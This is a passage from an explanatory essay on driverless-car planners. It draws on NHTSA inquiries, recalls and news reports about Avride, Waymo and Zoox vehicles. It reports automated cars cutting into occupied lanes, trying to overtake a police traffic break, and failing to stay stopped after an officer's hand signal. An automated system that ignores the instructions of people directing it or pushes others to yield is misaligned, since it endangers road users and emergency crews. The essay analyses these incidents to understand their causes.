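Avride, the company whose delivery robot Carolyn Marvin blocked in Philadelphia, also operates automated cars in Texas. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 16 crashes involving these cars, which caused property damage and one alleged minor injury. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), describes videos of Avride cars changing lanes into other vehicles or into their path. In other videos, the cars failed to slow for vehicles ahead or hit stationary objects partly blocking the lane. In every case, a human operator was in the driver's seat.

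NHTSA wrote that the behaviour of Avride's cars "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Avride replied that most of the cars had been travelling at low speed and that many of the events "were precipitated by the actions of other road users", as David Shepardson reported for Reuters. The company also said it had made technical and operational changes in response to each incident.

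In August, Avride recalled the software on all 223 affected systems. Its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) covers only the sideways movements. Under certain conditions, the software could merge or swerve into the next lane without yielding to a vehicle there or leaving enough room. It could do this too suddenly for the operator to step in. Avride attributed the problem to software that might make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence".

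Neither the inquiry nor the recall report establishes that the cars were pushing in and relying on other drivers to brake, like the best-response planner described earlier, although the word "assertiveness" suggests it. The high confidence could have been about how much room there was, how fast the other vehicle was going or whether its driver would slow down. A planner that never predicts that anyone will react will still cut in front of people if it overestimates the gap.

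The other crashes count somewhat against the simple explanation. A planner can't have relied on a stationary object to give way, so Avride's software must have had at least one other weakness. It could have had several, and some of the lane-change crashes may still have happened because the planner predicted that a driver would brake.

If Avride's logs include the software's forecasts, they could probably show whether the planner was relying on the neighbouring driver to react. An investigator would compare the forecast of what that driver would do if the car changed lanes with the forecast for the car staying put. The planner was relying on a reaction if the driver braked only in the first forecast, and it wasn't if both forecasts were the same. A planner that makes only independent predictions would have just one forecast.

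Avride limited the software's sideways movements, restricted which lanes it could enter, and blocked lane changes when it detected a potential conflict. These constraints would prevent a bad merge whether the planner had misjudged the gap or the other driver, so they don't show which explanation is right. They may also make the cars wait more, but Avride gave no figures on that.

Avride finished installing these updates on 27 April 2026, nine days before NHTSA opened its inquiry. It said they had resolved the problem but didn't report how many incidents had happened since, which would be the most obvious test. A further update warns the operator of a possible collision during a lane change. Avride had installed it on 60% of the fleet by 8 August and aimed to finish by the end of that month.

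The two documents also give different numbers of events. Avride wrote that the inquiry cited 21 incidents, while NHTSA's opening document reports 16 crashes.

### Interference with emergency crews

In all the models so far, the people around the machine are pursuing their own goals, but police officers, firefighters and road workers are often there to tell others what to do.

In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to driverless-car developers about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) describes cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison rejected the defence that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and called developers to meetings by the end of the month to explain their solutions.

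The letter names no companies and gives no number of incidents, so it can't show how common the problem is. It also groups together failures that probably have different causes. For example, a car that stops in front of an ambulance may have frozen, while one that drives past a flare may not have recognised it.

In June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, the firefighters hadn't yet put out any cones. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with the help of a remote worker. The firefighters then blocked two of the three lanes with cones. This looks mainly like a failure to detect the scene, and nobody had yet given the car an instruction it could have followed.

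### The traffic break on Highway 280

An incident in San Francisco in November 2026 is closer to a misunderstood instruction. California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break, which Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. One or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, keeping everyone behind them and opening a clear stretch of road ahead. Officers use this to remove debris or to slow traffic before it reaches an accident. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California, but naturally stayed behind the weaving police car.

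Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that a Waymo car tried to pass and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited the incident when it announced that it had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways from 11 November. But the DMV's main stated reason for the ban was the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones, not the incident in the better-known patrol-car video.

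The DMV's account doesn't include what the software predicted, but the same events could have happened even if its forecast was correct. Suppose the patrol car is moving forward at 50 km/h and takes six seconds to weave from one side of the freeway to the other. An automated car 30 metres behind it, travelling at 100 km/h, draws level in just over two seconds. If the patrol car is then on the far side, the automated car has plenty of room to pass. A planner with a perfect forecast of the weaving would find a collision-free path, while a less certain planner might stay back.

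In a traffic break, a police officer weaves across the lanes to slow the traffic behind. A human driver works out why the police car is moving that way and concludes that nobody should overtake. A planner that predicts only where the car will be next can get every position right and still disrupt the traffic break by overtaking.

### What an officer's gesture adds

A police officer directing traffic at a junction shows the difference even more clearly. The officer can signal the car to stop or wave it through while standing in the same place. The correct forecast of the officer's motion is the same in both cases, so a planner that receives only a forecast path for the officer can't reliably tell whether the car should stop or go.

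In the notation used earlier for crowds, a raised palm hardly changes the officer's part of f, the paths of other people. It should restrict which paths f_R the car is allowed to take, much as a red light does. The gesture is also evidence about the rest of the traffic, because the officer may be about to release vehicles from another direction. A good forecaster could learn to expect those vehicles from recordings, but a planner that uses the forecast only to avoid them would drive past the palm whenever the junction looked empty.

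An officer's gesture also solves a problem that the game-theoretic models leave open, which is how the car and the driver settle on the same equilibrium. If the officer waves the car in and holds the driver back, both know who goes first, and neither gains by disobeying as long as the other obeys. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. It depends on both receiving the signal. If the car misses it, the driver may still act on it, and the two can end up with a combination of actions that neither would have chosen.

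A car also has to keep following an instruction after receiving it. Waymo's other recall in November 2026 covered intersections where officers or other emergency staff were directing traffic by hand. Rivers reports that all 4,488 of the company's vehicles were recalled because they could fail to stay stopped after a police hand signal. Claims Journal traces the recall to a collision that happened after a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions and something had then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

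A likely explanation is that the car stopped applying the instruction once it could no longer detect the officer. When a passing lorry hides the officer, the planning loop's latest measurements don't include them, but a forecaster can fill this gap by predicting that the officer is still standing there. That would stop the car from hitting the officer, but it wouldn't keep the car where it is unless the software had also stored the command. Waymo's description fits this explanation, but neither it nor the news reports confirm it. If the explanation is right, the failure resembles the one in Tempe, where the software discarded its earlier data on a pedestrian's movement.

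Hogan raises a harder question about whose gestures should count. If a car obeyed anyone who waved it through a red light, people could easily misdirect it, but if it obeyed only uniformed officers, it would ignore a construction worker or a bystander helping after a crash. Human drivers judge this from the whole situation. An imitation policy could learn some of that judgement from recorded drivers, who also stop for raised palms, but it would need examples of many uncommon situations.

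### Failures with other causes

Some serious failures around people provide little evidence about how planners model them. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more times on 9 November, according to Rivers. People work in those lanes, so these failures put them at risk. Waymo had already recalled its software that summer over the same kind of failure. It attributed the failure behind that recall to "failing to recognize the construction zone", giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Even a perfect model of construction workers wouldn't correct a failure to recognize the zone.

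The same applies to cars that slowed but didn't stop for flooded lanes, as described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This could happen without anyone else involved.

A Zoox recall from May 2025 concerned a detection failure, but it is easier to misread as a planning failure because it involves a person. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox described a rare situation in which someone is lying on the ground right beside a car that is stopped or barely moving. The car could lose track of the person and drive off. Treating the person as an obstacle would have kept them safe, but the planner could not do that once the car had lost track of them.

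In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, and Claims Journal reports that NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. Until the investigators describe what the software detected and predicted, the crash can't support any of the explanations discussed here.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Even a long list of incidents doesn't show that automated cars are more dangerous than human drivers, who also hit pedestrians and ignore police officers. That comparison needs a rate:

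relative rate = (automated crashes ÷ automated miles) / (human crashes ÷ human miles)

In figures from September 2026 that Rivers cites, Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That is a relative rate of 0.05, where 1 would mean that Waymo's cars and human drivers are equally likely to crash over the same distance. For injury crashes involving pedestrians, Waymo's chief safety officer gave The Robot Report a ratio of twelve to one, or about 92% fewer for Waymo's cars. The pedestrian figure is about a year older.

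These large differences make it hard to argue that Waymo's planners handle people badly overall. But the figures are Waymo's own, and the human miles they are compared with need to come from similar conditions, because crash rates vary with road type, weather and time of day. Waymo says it uses statistically comparable benchmarks. Its results don't apply to Avride or Zoox, which use different software.

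A low crash rate doesn't show which model of people a planner uses, either. Human drivers have many of their worst crashes when they are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone. A car that does none of these things could have a much better record than human drivers even if it treated everyone nearby as a moving obstacle. The pedestrian figure is more relevant, but a car that stopped for everyone would do well on that too.

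Most of the Waymo incidents above would hardly affect the company's serious-crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions in its 11 closed-lane incidents that autumn, and none from the school-bus behaviour that led to 12 citations. Both crashes with the towed pickup were minor. So Waymo can have a very good crash record and still have a serious problem following instructions.

### Which events get counted

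NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that happen while their automated driving systems are in use. Nobody collects reports in the same way from human drivers, who often settle minor collisions without calling the police.

Comparing Avride's 16 crashes directly with the human crash rate is misleading because they include minor contacts that might never have appeared in the human figure. At the rate given earlier for American drivers, one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, 16 crashes would correspond to about 13 million kilometres. Each of Avride's roughly 200 cars would have had to drive about 440 kilometres a day for five months to cover that distance, which is unlikely. Avride therefore seems much worse than human drivers on this comparison, but nobody can work out the real ratio without its mileage and a count of comparable human scrapes. Comparisons of serious crashes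 are more reliable because both sides usually report them.

A raw count also includes crashes in which the automated car was hardly to blame. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, an unofficial copy of one of these reports, describes a Waymo car turning left in San Francisco in February 2026. When the light turned green, the car moved forward and then stopped to let oncoming traffic pass, as a left-turning car normally would. The driver behind also stopped at first, but then drove into the back of the Waymo. The report lists a minor injury and gives the Waymo's speed as zero.

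Unnecessary braking can cause rear-end crashes, so it would be a mistake to leave them all out. A Zoox recall report published by NHTSA describes a test car in Las Vegas that braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it in April 2024. A motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, ran into the back of the car. Four days later, a motorcyclist riding between lanes hit the back of another Zoox test car in San Francisco. The first crash shows that excessive caution towards one person can injure or endanger another, but not how often this happens.

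Public attention also affects which events become known. The attempt to pass the patrol car became widely known because a driver's video of it spread. Waymo also has far more cars than Avride or Zoox, so it will produce more incidents and more videos even if each of its cars is safer. The company was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas when Potter wrote *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

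The largest gap is probably in events that never become crashes. In the merging example where 5% of drivers are inattentive, a car that merges 100 times makes about 95 drivers brake and crashes with about five. Only the five crashes must be reported. A car that always waits has no crashes to report, however many people it holds up. Crash data can therefore reveal that a planner relies too much on others to yield, once some of them fail to, but they are a poor measure of how often it forces people to brake and almost useless for detecting freezing.

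Companies have better data than this. For its response to NHTSA, Avride reviewed records of near misses and of times when the software stopped driving or the operator took over. Those records could help show how often its cars made other drivers brake or swerve without a collision, but Avride left the figures out of its recall report.
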